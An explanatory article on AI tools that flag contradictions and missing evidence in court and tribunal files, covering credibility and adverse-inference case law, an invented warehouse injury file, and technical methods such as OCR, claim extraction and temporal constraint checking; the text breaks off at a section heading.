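# AI that flags contradictions and missing evidence in court and tribunal cases, and how to keep credibility findings with the human adjudicator

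## What an adjudicator decides and what a flag is

Software that flags contradictions and missing evidence reads the documents in a legal case and lists places where two of them appear to conflict or where something that should be there is missing. The list goes to the adjudicator, the person who decides the case. This may be a judge, a tribunal member, an arbitrator or a government official, such as an asylum officer who interviews a refugee and then grants or refuses the claim. The case file is all the statements, reports and other documents before the adjudicator. It can run to thousands of pages, and even a careful reader will miss things.

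Each entry on the list is a flag, a notice that two passages appear to conflict or that an expected item is not in the file. It does not include an explanation or a judgment about who is right. This restriction matters because contradictions are also a standard reason for disbelieving people. *Assessment of credibility in claims for refugee protection* (2020), the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's guide to the case law, lists inconsistencies, contradictions and omissions among the things the Board's members may consider when deciding whether to believe someone. A list of contradictions can therefore easily look like a list of reasons not to believe a witness, but deciding whether to believe the witness is the adjudicator's job.

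### The documents and the decisions

Much of a typical file consists of people's accounts of what they saw, heard or did. The Ministry of Justice's *Civil Procedure Rules* for England and Wales define a witness statement as a signed written statement containing the evidence that the person could give orally. Their glossary defines an affidavit as a written, sworn statement of evidence. *Practice Direction 32*, which supplements the rules, generally uses "affidavit" to include an affirmation, which is for people who prefer not to swear.

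In an expert report, a doctor, engineer or accountant gives an opinion on a technical matter that the adjudicator could not settle alone. Many expert reports also contain a second-hand account, which is easy to confuse with the expert's opinion. In *Denton Hall Legal Services and others v Fifield* (2006), a decision of the English Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Buxton separated a doctor's opinion from the doctor's record of what the patient said. He held that the record is not at that stage evidence that the patient said those words. So when a medical report gives the date of an accident, the date probably came from the patient, and the doctor could have misheard or mistyped it.

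The adjudicator uses this material to make findings of fact, which are decisions that something did or did not happen. Nolo's legal dictionary entry *finding term* distinguishes a finding of fact from a conclusion of law. For example, an adjudicator who decides that a worker slipped on a wet floor is making a finding of fact, and one who decides that her employer therefore owes her compensation is making a conclusion of law.

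Findings of fact are all or nothing. Lord Hoffmann said in *In re B (Children)* (2008), a child-protection case in the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom: "There is no room for a finding that it might have happened." If the adjudicator remains in doubt, the burden of proof settles the matter. One party has to prove the fact, and if that party fails, the law treats the fact as not having happened. In civil cases, proof means showing that the fact is more probable than not, so a judge who thinks it only slightly more likely than not that the floor was wet must treat it as wet for the rest of the case. Baroness Hale added that judges can generally make up their minds without relying on the burden, but that they may not leave the question undecided. A flag can leave two incompatible passages unresolved indefinitely, but an adjudicator must resolve the conflict if the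 outcome of the case depends on it.

A credibility finding is the adjudicator's decision on whether, and how far, to believe a person's evidence. The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada, following Justice Grammond's judgment in *Magonza*, divides credibility into honesty and accuracy. An honest witness may still be wrong because she had a poor view or because years have passed. Disbelief on one point does not decide the case, since the Board's members must still assess whatever evidence they do find credible. The adjudicator must also give reasons. In a passage quoted in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *JH v MF* judgment, Sir James Munby described the judge's task as letting the parties understand why they won or lost and giving an appeal court enough to decide whether the judgment can stand.

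### Four steps from a conflict to a decision

When two passages in a file conflict and the adjudicator ends up disbelieving one of the people behind them, four separate steps have taken place. Someone noticed the conflict, someone judged that it mattered to the case, and the adjudicator settled on a reason why it arose and then decided whom to believe. In everyday speech, people merge these steps into a single remark, such as "her story doesn't add up", and a hurried reader of a case file can do the same.

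Some agencies train their staff to keep the stages apart. USCIS's *Credibility* (2016) is a training module for US Citizenship and Immigration Services officers who decide asylum and refugee claims. It became public after Catholic Charities of DC obtained it through a freedom of information request, according to *USCIS Guidance to RAIO Officers on Credibility* from the American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA). Under the module, an officer identifies the type of concern, determines whether it is material, tells the applicant about it, asks for an explanation, and assesses whether the explanation is reasonable. The last three steps serve to find out why the conflict arose. The officer must then judge credibility on the record as a whole.

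Noticing contradictions is largely mechanical, but people still get it wrong. The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada recounts a case, *Mohammed*, in which the tribunal thought that a claimant's testimony about when he went into hiding contradicted his written claim form. Nothing written in the form did so. The tribunal had assumed that the form listed events in chronological order and inferred a date from that. Justice Zinn, in the Federal Court, found this unreasonable because discrepancies "must be real and not speculative." In *Chun Sui Yuan v. Loretta E. Lynch* (2016), a US appeals court agreed with a Chinese asylum seeker, whom an immigration judge had largely disbelieved, that several of the supposed inconsistencies were illusory and that the real ones were immaterial or trivial.

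A contradiction or gap is material if it could affect the outcome. To judge that, a reader has to know what the law requires and what the parties dispute. In *Abdinur*, another case in the Canadian guide, an official held it against a man that he could not name the person who had accompanied him to Canada when he was five. The official was deciding whether the man had family in Somalia to rely on, and the court could see no obvious connection between the two.

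An adjudicator often needs facts from outside the file to decide why a conflict arose. One reasonable explanation that USCIS gives in a module for its officers is that the applicant wrote a date using his home country's calendar. Someone comparing the documents might guess this, but the applicant is the person to ask. In another example from the module, an applicant wrote that "unknown armed men" had accosted him and later testified that they were "death squads". USCIS advises the officer to ask him what he means by "death squads".

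Even when a contradiction is fully explained, the adjudicator must still decide whom to believe. The same module describes a Salvadoran who lied to an immigration enforcement officer by saying he was Mexican. An immigration judge found him ineligible for asylum because of the lie. A federal appeals court held that this was an error, because a man afraid of deportation to El Salvador had a good reason to tell that lie, so it fitted his claim. Mondaq's *Lewis v Shimokawa* (2012) recounts an Australian road-accident case in which two bystanders agreed that the plaintiff was standing with them when the defendant's vehicle hit, but placed her at different positions relative to her own car. The trial judge thought that these small differences made their evidence more credible, and an appeal judge agreed, although a count of contradictions would have made it seem less so.

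The order of the steps can vary. *Inferring a Lack of Credibility*, a post on the Canadian law blog Meurrens on Immigration, puts materiality last, after the person has had a chance to respond and the adjudicator has assessed the answer. The order makes little difference to an adjudicator who does all four steps, but it matters more when someone proposes delegating one of them.

A flag belongs to the noticing step, and the central question is whether software can take over that step without also taking over the other three. Judges already get similar help from clerks and the parties' lawyers, who draw up chronologies and point out conflicts, and nobody thinks the clerk has decided the case by doing so. But the steps may not separate cleanly. A long file may contain hundreds of trivial mismatches, and a list of them all is close to useless, but software that selects among them has begun to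 judge materiality. The wording of a flag can also imply a reason ("the witness changed her account") or a verdict ("unreliable"). And *Mohammed* suggests that noticing itself sometimes depends on an assumption about what a passage means.

### An invented case file

The following case is invented. A warehouse worker seeks compensation from her employer for a fall at work. The file contains five documents.

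- (A) In her witness statement, the worker says that she fell at 14:10 on 3 March and told her supervisor in person within ten minutes.
- (B) In his witness statement, the supervisor says that he left at 13:30 that day and first heard of the fall on 5 March.
- (C) The warehouse gate log shows the supervisor's card leaving at 14:40 on 3 March.
- (D) A medical report dated 6 March records a fall on 2 March.
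- (E) The employer's written response to the claim cites an affidavit from a first-aider. The affidavit is not in the file.

Software that compares passages and checks that every cited document is present should produce four flags here. Each has at least one innocent and one damaging explanation.

| Flag | Passages | An innocent explanation | A damaging explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure time | Supervisor: left at 13:30 (B). Gate log: card out at 14:40 (C). | A colleague carried his card out later, or he misremembers when he left. | He was still on site at 14:20 and gave a false time to hide it. |
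| Report of the fall | Worker: told him in person by 14:20 on 3 March (A). Supervisor: gone by then, first heard on 5 March (B). | She told another manager and has since confused the two men. | She invented the conversation, or he is denying one that took place. |
| Date of the fall | Worker: 3 March (A). Medical report: 2 March (D). | The doctor misheard or mistyped the date. | She fell on another day, perhaps away from work, and changed the date to suit the claim. |
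| Missing affidavit | Employer's response cites it (E). The file does not contain it. | Someone forgot to attach it. | The employer held it back because it helps the worker. |

Strictly, a contradiction is a pair of statements that cannot both be true as they stand. The two accounts of the report to the supervisor fit that definition, and so do the two dates, if the worker and the doctor mean the same fall. The departure times do not quite fit, because the log tracks a card, which somebody else may have been carrying. They still deserve a flag, since an apparent conflict is enough for one. The missing affidavit is a gap, which is an item absent from the file even though the file mentions it, a rule requires it or the issues call for it. Whether the adjudicator may hold its absence against the employer (an adverse inference) is a question of law.

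The medical report behind the date flag could be wrong, although clinical records are usually reliable. Solicitors Journal's *When medical records do not tell everything* discusses a case in which the Court of Appeal recognised that reliability, because health professionals make the records as part of their duties and to assist the patient's care, but stressed that other evidence can show them to be wrong. The Quarterly Medical Law Review's *HXC (by her litigation friend) JXS vs Hind, Craze* (2021) reproduces the judge's observation that a doctor may take a shorter history because of pressure of work. *Records vs Recollections* (2021), a notice posted by sally on the Inner Temple Library's website, reports that the judge in a 2021 English case about a birth preferred a mother's evidence about events 17 years earlier despite a medical note made at the time. The warehouse worker's doctor wrote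 only a few days after the fall, whichever date is right, but did not see it happen.

How much a flag matters depends on the other flags and on what the parties dispute. If she fell on 2 March, the supervisor's movements on the afternoon of 3 March lose most of their importance. If the employer accepts that she fell at work and disputes only whether she reported it promptly, a one-day error in a medical report may hardly matter, while the conversation with the supervisor becomes central. The five documents do not show which of these disputes the adjudicator faces.

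Resolving the departure flag would also leave other questions open. If the adjudicator concludes that the supervisor carried his own card out at 14:40, the worker could have told him about her fall, but it does not follow that she did. If he left at 13:30, as he says, she could still have fallen exactly as she describes and be wrong only about whom she told. Software that printed "the gate log supports the worker" would have picked one explanation for the conflict and favoured her account on that basis.

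The four flags affect both sides. The departure time and the missing affidavit are awkward for the employer, the date is awkward for the worker, and the report of the fall is awkward for whichever of the two witnesses is wrong. A system that flagged only the date would make no false statement, but it would leave the adjudicator doubting only the worker.

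## How the law treats contradictions, missing evidence and credibility

The rules of the court or tribunal determine what an adjudicator may do with a flag. Some rules allow a minor inconsistency to count against a person's whole account, while others generally bar the adjudicator from relying on a contradiction until the witness has had a chance to explain it. Missing evidence can count against the party that should have produced it, but in some hearings the adjudicator has to look for it.

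### Why credibility stays with the adjudicator who heard the evidence

Appeal courts rarely replace a credibility finding with their own. They usually work from transcripts and documents, whereas the first adjudicator saw the witness answer questions and heard the answers alongside everything else in the case. In *Tullow Uganda v Heritage Oil* (2013), Mr Justice Burton said that before he could conclude that an apparently honest professional had deliberately misled the court, he needed to see how the witness responded to that suggestion. The UK Supreme Court later quoted this passage.

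Clinical Negligence Blog's *Witnesses of fact* (2018) reports that in *Manzi v King's College Hospital* the English Court of Appeal thought it inappropriate to interfere with a trial judge's evaluation unless it was perverse. Appeals about missing evidence are just as difficult. In *Royal Mail Group Ltd v Efobi*, Lord Leggatt (2021) held that a party who challenges a tribunal for not drawing a conclusion from a witness's absence must show that no reasonable tribunal could have failed to draw it, which he called "an extremely hard test to satisfy".

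US law is at least as deferential in asylum cases. A federal court must accept an immigration judge's findings of fact unless the evidence would compel any reasonable adjudicator to conclude otherwise. In *Garland v. Ming Dai* (2021), the US Supreme Court rejected one federal appeals court's rule that applicants' testimony had to be treated as credible unless the immigration authorities had explicitly disbelieved it.

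Courts do not defer to a finding that rests on a misreading. The courts in *Mohammed* and *Yuan* could see from the papers that some of the supposed contradictions did not exist. They would have found it much harder to assess an adjudicator's general impression that a witness was evasive. A mistaken AI flag is therefore fairly easy to correct on appeal if the adjudicator cites it in the written reasons, but hard to correct if it only made the adjudicator more suspicious.

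### How much an inconsistency counts

In *Faryna v Chorny* (1952), the British Columbia Court of Appeal warned judges against choosing between witnesses with a stake in the result by demeanour alone, or how sincere they seem. The judge should also compare the account with the surrounding circumstances. The "real test" was whether the account was in "harmony with the preponderance of the probabilities" that a practical and informed person would recognise in that place and those conditions. Alexi's *What is the test for credibility in a criminal case?* quotes another part of the passage, where the court listed some elements of credibility, including the witness's opportunity to know the facts, memory, and ability to describe what happened.

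Under this test a contradiction has no fixed weight. A witness who gives two different times for a meeting may still give a more probable account of what happened there than a fluent witness who never contradicts himself. The adjudicator needs to know how things normally work in the place in question, and the file may not include that. In the warehouse case, for instance, it would help to know whether staff often carry each other's gate cards.

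Leggatt put much more weight on documents in *Gestmin SGPS SA v Credit Suisse (UK) Ltd* (2013), which he decided as a High Court judge. He drew on psychological research to describe how litigation alters what witnesses remember. A witness statement may go through several drafts, and months later the witness rereads it, along with other documents, before going to court. By then the witness's memory depends increasingly on this material, true or false, and less on the original events.

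He advised judges in commercial trials to "place little if any reliance at all on witnesses' recollections" of meetings and conversations, and to draw inferences instead from the documents and from known or probable facts. The website 3willows reproduces this advice as part of a later judgment. He still saw a use for oral evidence, which, in the summary by the law firm Reed Smith, allows the court to scrutinise the documents and to gauge a witness's personality, motivations and working practices.

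Not every judge accepts this advice as a general principle. Quarterly Medical Law Review's *CXB v North West Anglia NHS Foundation Trust [2019] EWHC 2053 (QB)* (2019) reports Judge Gore's complaint that *Gestmin* appeared to gain authority simply because more and more judges relied on it. He called this approach "fraught with danger". The people who write documents also rely on memory. Hill Dickinson's *Encoding of memories, witness and documentary evidence* describes a case in which two "patently honest and truthful" witnesses disagreed about what someone had said at a meeting about eight years earlier. One of them had written a note within a day of the meeting, and the judge had to consider how memory can affect even a note written that soon.

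The US asylum statute, 8 U.S.C. 1158, gives inconsistency a wider role than either of these cases does. Its credibility clause, officially published in GovInfo's *Asylum*, lets an adjudicator consider whether an applicant's statements agree with each other and with the rest of the evidence. The adjudicator may rely on any inconsistency, inaccuracy or falsehood, whether or not it "goes to the heart of the applicant's claim". Before Congress added the clause in 2005, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had held that an inconsistency should go to the heart of the claim. In a 2021 decision excerpted by Alexi, the court accepted that this was no longer the law. The clause is unchanged in the April 2026 text in PolicyRisk's *Asylum*.

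The clause permits this reasoning but does not require it. The adjudicator must consider the totality of the circumstances, including those in which the applicant made each statement, so an officer could disregard a wrong date if the applicant was exhausted when she gave it. Still, a long list of minor mismatches is riskier in a US asylum case than under *Faryna*, because the adjudicator could cite almost any of them as a reason for disbelief. The court in *Yuan*, however, was not persuaded by trivial ones.

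### Giving the witness a chance to explain

Under the rule in *Browne v Dunn*, a party who wants the court to reject a witness's evidence must normally challenge it in cross-examination, when lawyers question the other side's witnesses. The rule takes its name from an 1893 libel case in the House of Lords. Counsel had asked the jury to disbelieve witnesses who said they had instructed a solicitor, but had never suggested to them in the witness box that this was untrue. Lord Herschell objected that the witnesses might have been able to explain the suspicious circumstances if asked. Australian courts also apply the rule. The Judicial Commission of NSW covers it in *Inferences*, its guidance for judges, which two judges updated in July 2026.

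The leading modern English decision is the UK Supreme Court's *TUI UK Ltd v Griffiths* (2023). Mr Griffiths fell ill on a package holiday and sued the travel company. His expert, Professor Pennington, concluded that the hotel's food and drink were the likely cause. The company neither cross-examined him nor called its own expert on the cause. Instead it attacked the gaps in his reasoning in its closing submissions, and the trial judge dismissed the claim. The Supreme Court unanimously held that she had denied Mr Griffiths a fair trial. The rule requiring a party to put its challenges to a witness in cross-examination protects experts as well as witnesses of fact, and it covers challenges to accuracy as well as honesty.

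Professor Pennington's report did have some gaps. The Supreme Court called it terse and said that it could have included more reasoning. Even if software had given the trial judge an accurate list of these defects, she would still have been wrong to decide the case on them.

The rule has exceptions. A party need not put a trivial point to a witness, or offer a chance to explain evidence that is manifestly unbelievable. *Highway liability grass verges and evidential rules on abandoned witnesses statement evidence*, from Farrar's Building, discusses a 2025 case in which the Court of Appeal allowed an appeal by a cyclist who had fallen into a hidden hole. The case raised questions about "manifestly incredible" evidence. Two of the exceptions in *TUI* concern contradictions, and apply when an expert report is inconsistent on its face or when the factual evidence contradicts what the expert assumed.

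Sometimes the judge notices a problem only after the witness has left. In *Chen v Ng* (2017), which the judgment on the National Archives website discusses, the Privy Council held that a judge had acted unfairly by disbelieving a witness on two grounds that nobody had put to him. The court, which sits in London and hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries and territories, also accepted that lawyers cannot put every point in a complex case. If a judge sees the significance of a point only when writing the judgment, the question is whether the trial as a whole was fair. In *Deepak Fertilizers* (2002), Lord Justice Latham said that judges should be particularly cautious about rejecting evidence if they have not signalled their concern. A flag is therefore most useful before or during the hearing. If it first appears during drafting, the judge may need to go back to the parties before relying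 on it.

Asylum interviews often have no opposing lawyer to raise a contradiction, so the official has to do it. Under Article 16 of the EU's Directive 2013/32/EU, the authorities must give applicants a chance to explain missing elements and any inconsistencies or contradictions in their statements. Regulation 2024/1348, which replaces the directive for applications lodged from 12 June 2026, keeps this requirement. The Home Office's *Asylum interviews* guidance gives British officials a similar instruction.

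UNHCR's *Asylum Interviews in the UK* (2026) found that the Home Office had refused asylum claims on credibility grounds without anyone putting the concern to the applicant. The UN refugee agency observed interviews, audited files and talked to Home Office staff in late 2024 and early 2025. EIN's *UNHCR publishes audit of Home Office asylum interviews, calls for improvements* reproduces the main figures. Of the 60 interviews that the auditors observed or reviewed, 27 ended with credibility issues unresolved, and officials decided 17 of those cases without a further interview. In 19 of the 60, the full basis of the claim remained unclear. An earlier UNHCR audit, which EIN also covered, had also found refusals based on concerns that nobody had put to the applicant.

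Sixty interviews is a small sample, and the 17 decisions were not necessarily wrongful refusals. UNHCR warned of a real risk that officials would refuse people who need protection and grant asylum to people who are not entitled to it. The Home Office accepted seven of the ten recommendations in full and three in part, and the accepted measures include better training in questioning and credibility assessment.

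The interview can create contradictions. The auditors found problems with interpreting in half of the interviews they observed, including interpreters who summarised answers instead of translating them in full. Software that compared the transcript of such an interview with the applicant's written statement might flag an omission when the applicant had given the detail and the interpreter had left it out.

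A chance to explain can also hurt the applicant. Mr Dai, one of the two applicants in *Ming Dai*, had not disclosed that his wife and daughter had voluntarily returned to China. When confronted, he told what the US Supreme Court summary calls the "real story" of why he had stayed in the United States, and the immigration judge found that his testimony undermined his claim.

### When missing evidence counts against a party

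In *Wisniewski v Central Manchester Health Authority* (1998), Lord Justice Brooke set out the usual English conditions for an adverse inference. A court may draw one when a witness who probably had important evidence on an issue is absent or silent. The inference can weaken the evidence of the party who should have called the witness or strengthen the other side's evidence on that issue. The other side must first have produced some evidence on the issue, however weak. A satisfactory reason for the absence rules out the inference, and a credible but imperfect one may reduce its effect.

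In *Efobi*, Leggatt warned against turning these conditions into technical rules. He wanted tribunals to use common sense and consider whether the witness was available, what the witness could have said, what other evidence there was and how much the point mattered. Mr Efobi, a postman with computing qualifications, had applied unsuccessfully for more than 30 other jobs at Royal Mail and alleged race discrimination. Royal Mail called two managers who knew how recruitment worked, but nobody who had rejected him. Software could properly flag that gap, yet the Supreme Court found no error in the tribunal's decision to infer nothing from it. Mr Efobi's lawyers had argued for inferring that the successful candidates were of a different race and that the recruiters had known his, but the court did not think the tribunal had to draw either inference from the recruiters' absence.

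Australian courts apply a similar rule from *Jones v Dunkel* (1959). In that case, a widow sued a truck owner over a fatal collision, and the owner did not call the truck's driver as a witness (Survive Law, *Jones v Dunkel (1959) 101 CLR 298*, 2021). An Australian judge explained, in a passage in *Inferences arising from failure to call a witness* (2009), that if a party does not explain a witness's absence, the court may infer that the missing evidence would not have helped that party. This is weaker than inferring that the evidence would have harmed the party. A court cannot draw an unfavourable inference from the absence alone and needs other evidence as a basis for it (Mondaq, *Gaskell v Denkas Building Services Pty Limited*).

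Missing documents can count against the party responsible for their absence. 33 Bedford Row's *The Importance of Contemporary Documents* quotes a passage about documents that would probably have existed if a witness's account were true. According to the passage, if the party relying on that witness is responsible for the documents being missing, the judge may be able to draw an inference from their absence. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), an employer had failed in its duty to measure noise on its boats. The Court of Appeal held that in that situation a court should judge the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically.

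In *Alexander Johnstone -v- Fawcett's Garage* (2025), a claimant asked the Court of Appeal to extend this principle. His wife had worked in a garage office and later died of mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos. He argued that because the garage had no air-monitoring records, the trial judge should have accepted his expert's much higher estimate of her exposure. The court rejected this argument, for reasons quoted in Civil Litigation Brief's *Proving things 260 court of appeal judgment on adverse inferences* (2025). The relevant regulations came into force only in March 1988, 12 to 18 months before she left the job. Nobody had shown that exposure was high enough to require long-term storage, so the garage would have had to keep the records for only five years, a period that ended more than two decades before the trial. The records would also have covered the workshop, not her office.

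This is a problem for any expected-evidence list, which sets out beforehand what a type of claim should contain. "Air-monitoring records" would be a sensible entry for an asbestos claim, but the adjudicator could not learn from the entry alone whether the garage should still have had them or what they could have proved. The records also could not have settled the main disagreement between the two experts, who had very different interpretations of a garage worker's evidence that he worked with asbestos one day a week. The judge did not accept that this meant eight solid hours of exposure.

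Under the regulation in eCFR's *Establishing asylum eligibility*, a US asylum applicant's credible testimony may be enough without corroboration, so a missing document may not be a gap in the case. If the adjudicator decides that the applicant should provide supporting evidence, the statute still excuses an applicant who does not have it and cannot reasonably obtain it.

### When the adjudicator has to look for the evidence

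An English civil judge normally decides a case on the evidence the parties choose to bring. In US disability hearings, by contrast, an administrative law judge at the Social Security Administration decides whether someone qualifies for benefits, usually with no lawyer arguing the government's side. In *Sims v. Apfel* (2000), four justices of the US Supreme Court described these proceedings as inquisitorial and said the judge has a duty to investigate the facts and develop the arguments on both sides.

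Under the Social Security regulations, the claimant has to prove that she is disabled, but before the agency can turn her down, it normally has to compile her medical history for at least the 12 months before she applied. It must also make every reasonable effort to help her get records from her doctors, which means requesting them and, if nothing arrives, following up once. If the evidence remains insufficient or inconsistent, the agency may contact the doctor again, ask for other records, pay for a medical examination or question the claimant.

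For these judges, a flag about a missing record is mainly a prompt to get it. Their duty extends only to reasonable efforts. If those fail, the judge decides on the available evidence, and the claimant may lose because her doctor never sent a record.

### The warehouse flags under different rules

The warehouse worker says she fell on 3 March, but the medical report gives 2 March. The table shows what an adjudicator could do with a flag for this discrepancy under four of the rules. The asylum statute is included only for comparison because it would not govern a compensation claim.

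| Rule | Use of the date flag |
|---|---|
| *Faryna* | The adjudicator considers which date better fits the other circumstances, such as the shifts she worked and when she sought treatment. |
| *Gestmin* | The adjudicator starts from the documents, but the date in the report probably came from the worker's own recollection. |
| US asylum statute | The adjudicator may count the discrepancy against her whole account, even if the exact date does not affect her claim, after considering all the circumstances. |
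| *Browne v Dunn* | The employer must normally ask her about the date before arguing that she changed it. |

If the parties dispute only whether she told her supervisor, the one-day difference in the date may be too minor for *Browne v Dunn* to require a question about it. Under the asylum statute, the difference could still help discredit her account of that conversation.

The first-aider's affidavit, which the employer cited but did not supply, could also lead to different results. In an English court, the worker would need some evidence of her own on the point the first-aider could have addressed, and her statement that she fell at 14:10 might be enough. If the employer explained that someone forgot to attach the affidavit and then produced it, there would be nothing to infer. If the employer gave no explanation, the judge could treat the worker's evidence as stronger but would not have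 to. An Australian judge could infer that the affidavit would not have helped the employer, but that would not prove it would have helped the worker. An adjudicator with a duty like a Social Security judge's would first ask the employer or the first-aider for a copy.

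## How software gets from a case file to a flag

The warehouse file has only five documents, so a careful reader could find all four flags by hand. For a file of thousands of pages, software has to split the work into steps. It turns images of pages into text, breaks the text into single claims, works out which claims concern the same people and events, chooses which to compare, tests those, and reports what it finds. An error in one step carries into the steps that follow. If the software reads 14:40 in the gate log as 11:40, the flag will be wrong even if every later step works perfectly.

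Most published systems of this kind look for conflicting clauses in contracts or policies. For example, *CLASH* (2026), by As Sami, Tang and colleagues, searches organisations' staff policies for rules that nobody could follow at the same time. Checking witness evidence takes much the same steps, plus a record of who said what and how they knew it.

### From page images to single claims

Many documents arrive as scans, so the software starts with optical character recognition (OCR) to convert them into text. Newer systems use vision-language models, which process images and text together and use context to predict what the page probably says. This can help with blurred print, but it is risky with evidence. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, explains that names and dates are more prone to error because context does less to determine them. The usual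 accuracy measure, character error rate (CER), doesn't reveal this because it counts a wrong digit in a date the same as any other wrong character. A model may also correct the source without flagging the change. If the warehouse doctor wrote "2 March" and the rest of the page pointed to 3 March, correcting the date would delete the contradiction.

Language and handwriting also affect how accurately software reads a file. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026), almost every model failed completely on at most 4 of 2,000 English documents, but one failed completely on nearly 30% of the Chinese ones. *Seeing Justice Clearly* (2025) tested OCR on legal documents in Marathi, an Indian language. The systems read print reasonably well but often dropped or confused handwritten characters, and these errors made the translations worse. An asylum file with handwritten foreign documents is therefore much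 harder for software to read than an English contract.

Next, the software splits the text into claims, which are single statements that make sense on their own. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a method built for fact-checking answers written by AI. A language model (a program that follows written instructions and produces text) first discards sentences that contain nothing verifiable. It then checks the rest for ambiguity and splits the clear ones into claims. When a claim needs context, Claimify often adds it in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]."

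Brackets would be useful in a case file because they mark words the witness did not use, such as the date the tribunal inferred in *Mohammed*. But Claimify also drops any sentence whose ambiguity it cannot resolve. That is sensible in fact-checking, but in a legal case the ambiguous sentence may be the one that matters, and a dropped sentence can never produce a flag. It would be safer to list such sentences separately for a person to read. The *CLASH* software discards clauses shorter than 15 characters, which in policies are nearly always headings or fragments. In an interview transcript, the same rule would remove a statement like "I never left.", which has 13 characters.

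Each claim also needs a speaker and a source. These are the main claims in the warehouse file, without the page numbers that a real system would add:

| Claim | Speaker | Document |
|---|---|---|
| She fell at 14:10 on 3 March. | Worker | A |
| She told the supervisor in person within ten minutes of falling. | Worker | A |
| He left at 13:30 on 3 March. | Supervisor | B |
| He first heard of the fall on 5 March. | Supervisor | B |
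| His card left at 14:40 on 3 March. | None (automatic record) | C |
| She fell on 2 March. | Doctor, probably repeating the worker | D |

Without the speaker column, the last claim would look like the doctor's own evidence against the worker.

### Matching people, events and times

The software then has to work out which claims are about the same things. "My manager" in one document may be "the supervisor" in another, and a gate log may contain only a card number, which the software must link to a person through another record. *Time as Structure* (Zhyrko, Verberne and Han, 2026) describes a program that calculates filing deadlines in UK employment cases. It often gave no answer because it failed to match the word "dismissal" with the statute's phrase "effective date of termination". The paper also describes an attempt to detect contradictions that the researchers had planted across pairs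 of documents. In a fresh test, the program found one of four, partly because the name of one event came out in Dutch on one run and in English on the next.

If a program matches two passages to the same event only when their dates agree, it will treat the worker's and the doctor's accounts as describing different falls and miss the contradiction. Zhyrko and colleagues changed their detector to treat a difference between two stated periods as the point in dispute, rather than as evidence that the passages were about different things. A program built this way will sometimes compare two falls that were separate, but the reader can see that and reject the flag. If a program wrongly treats one fall as two, it raises no flag for the reader to check.

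The software turns each date or time into an interval with an earliest and a latest value. "Within ten minutes" of a fall at 14:10 means between 14:10 and 14:20. Somebody has to choose the limits for "early March". Other expressions, such as "by 31 March", leave out the year, which has to come from elsewhere in the document. One of the programs in *Time as Structure* filled such blanks from a fixed default instead, and dated something in a 1984 document to 2020. *Time as Structure* keeps "three months" as three calendar months, because converting it to 90 days would give the wrong end date in most parts of the year.

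One system for calculating deadlines uses a language model to extract the dates and ordinary code to do the arithmetic. When GPT-5.4, the strongest model tested, did the whole job, two of its seven answers contradicted its own working. If the period could have started on any of several dates, the code gives no deadline and outputs the reason. In one case, the choice of date depended on when a continuing series of acts had ended. That was a legal judgment, so better reading of the text would not have settled it.

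### The timeline check

Once the times are numbers, software can test whether a sequence of events is possible. The worker says she told the supervisor in person, which must have happened after she fell at 14:10 and before he left. If he left at 13:30, as he says, this was impossible. If he left at 14:40, when the gate log shows his card going out, they could have spoken, and her "within ten minutes" puts the conversation between 14:10 and 14:20.

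Dechter, Meiri and Pearl (1991), in *Temporal constraint networks*, give the general method. Each event gets a variable for its time, and each claim about timing becomes a limit on the difference between two of them:

$$X_j - X_i \le c$$

A minimum difference is written the same way, with the signs reversed. In the warehouse case, *Z* is 13:00, *F* is the time of the fall, *R* the time of the report to the supervisor and *D* the time of his departure, all in minutes.

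| Claim | Constraint |
|---|---|
| He left at 13:30. | *D* − *Z* ≤ 30 |
| She told him in person, so no later than his departure. | *R* − *D* ≤ 0 |
| She told him after the fall, or at the earliest as it happened. | *F* − *R* ≤ 0 |
| She fell at 14:10. | *Z* − *F* ≤ −70 |

The last line means that the fall came at least 70 minutes after 13:00. If all four constraints hold, so does their sum. On the left every variable cancels, which leaves

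$$0 \le 30 + 0 + 0 - 70 = -40$$

This is false, so the four claims cannot all be true. With the gate log's time, the first limit becomes 100 and the sum becomes 0 ≤ 30, which is true, so the contradiction disappears. The other limits, such as the ten minutes, cause no new conflict.

For a larger file, the software draws a graph with a point for each event and an arrow for each constraint, labelled with its limit. A loop of arrows whose labels add up to less than zero, called a negative cycle, represents an impossible sum like the one above. Dechter and colleagues show that the constraints are consistent if and only if the graph has no negative cycle. If there is none, the shortest distances from the starting point to each event give times that satisfy every constraint. According to *On Restricted Disjunctive Temporal Problems* (2018), an algorithm can return either these times or a negative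 cycle, in time proportional to the number of events multiplied by the number of constraints. The cycle helps in writing the flag because it identifies a set of claims that clash.

Consistency is harder to check when a statement allows alternatives, as when a witness says that he left either before lunch or after the afternoon delivery. *Hyper Temporal Networks* (Comin, Posenato and Rizzi, 2015) notes that checking consistency with either/or constraints is NP-complete, which means that no known method is efficient in every large case. The simple approach is to test each combination separately, as with the supervisor's two departure times, but ten such two-way choices would require 1,024 tests.

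The check also depends on how exact the stated times are. The −40 in the sum means the two accounts conflict by 40 minutes. If the software allowed each clock time to be wrong by up to 15 minutes, the conflict would remain. If it allowed 20, the accounts would just fit and the adjudicator would see no flag. Whoever sets this tolerance decides which discrepancies are too small to mention, which is close to judging materiality.

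Comparing claims two at a time would miss this conflict, because each pair is compatible. The worker could have fallen at 14:10 and the supervisor could have left at 13:30. If he left later, she could have fallen at 14:10 and told him within ten minutes. If she fell earlier, she could have told him within ten minutes and he could still have left at 13:30. Only the three claims together are impossible. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that larger sets can also be inconsistent even when every pair of claims is compatible. Splitting text into small claims makes such cases more likely. If the software had kept the worker's two claims in one sentence, comparing it with the supervisor's statement could have found the conflict.

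Their system finds a minimal conflicting group, a set of claims that would become compatible if any one of them were removed. It then deletes claims until the rest agree, trying to keep as many as possible. Deletion may suit a program that summarises search results, but in a legal case, deleting the worker's account because it conflicts with more of the file would amount to a credibility finding by majority vote. Software for adjudicators should therefore stop once it has found the conflicting group.

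### Choosing which pairs to compare

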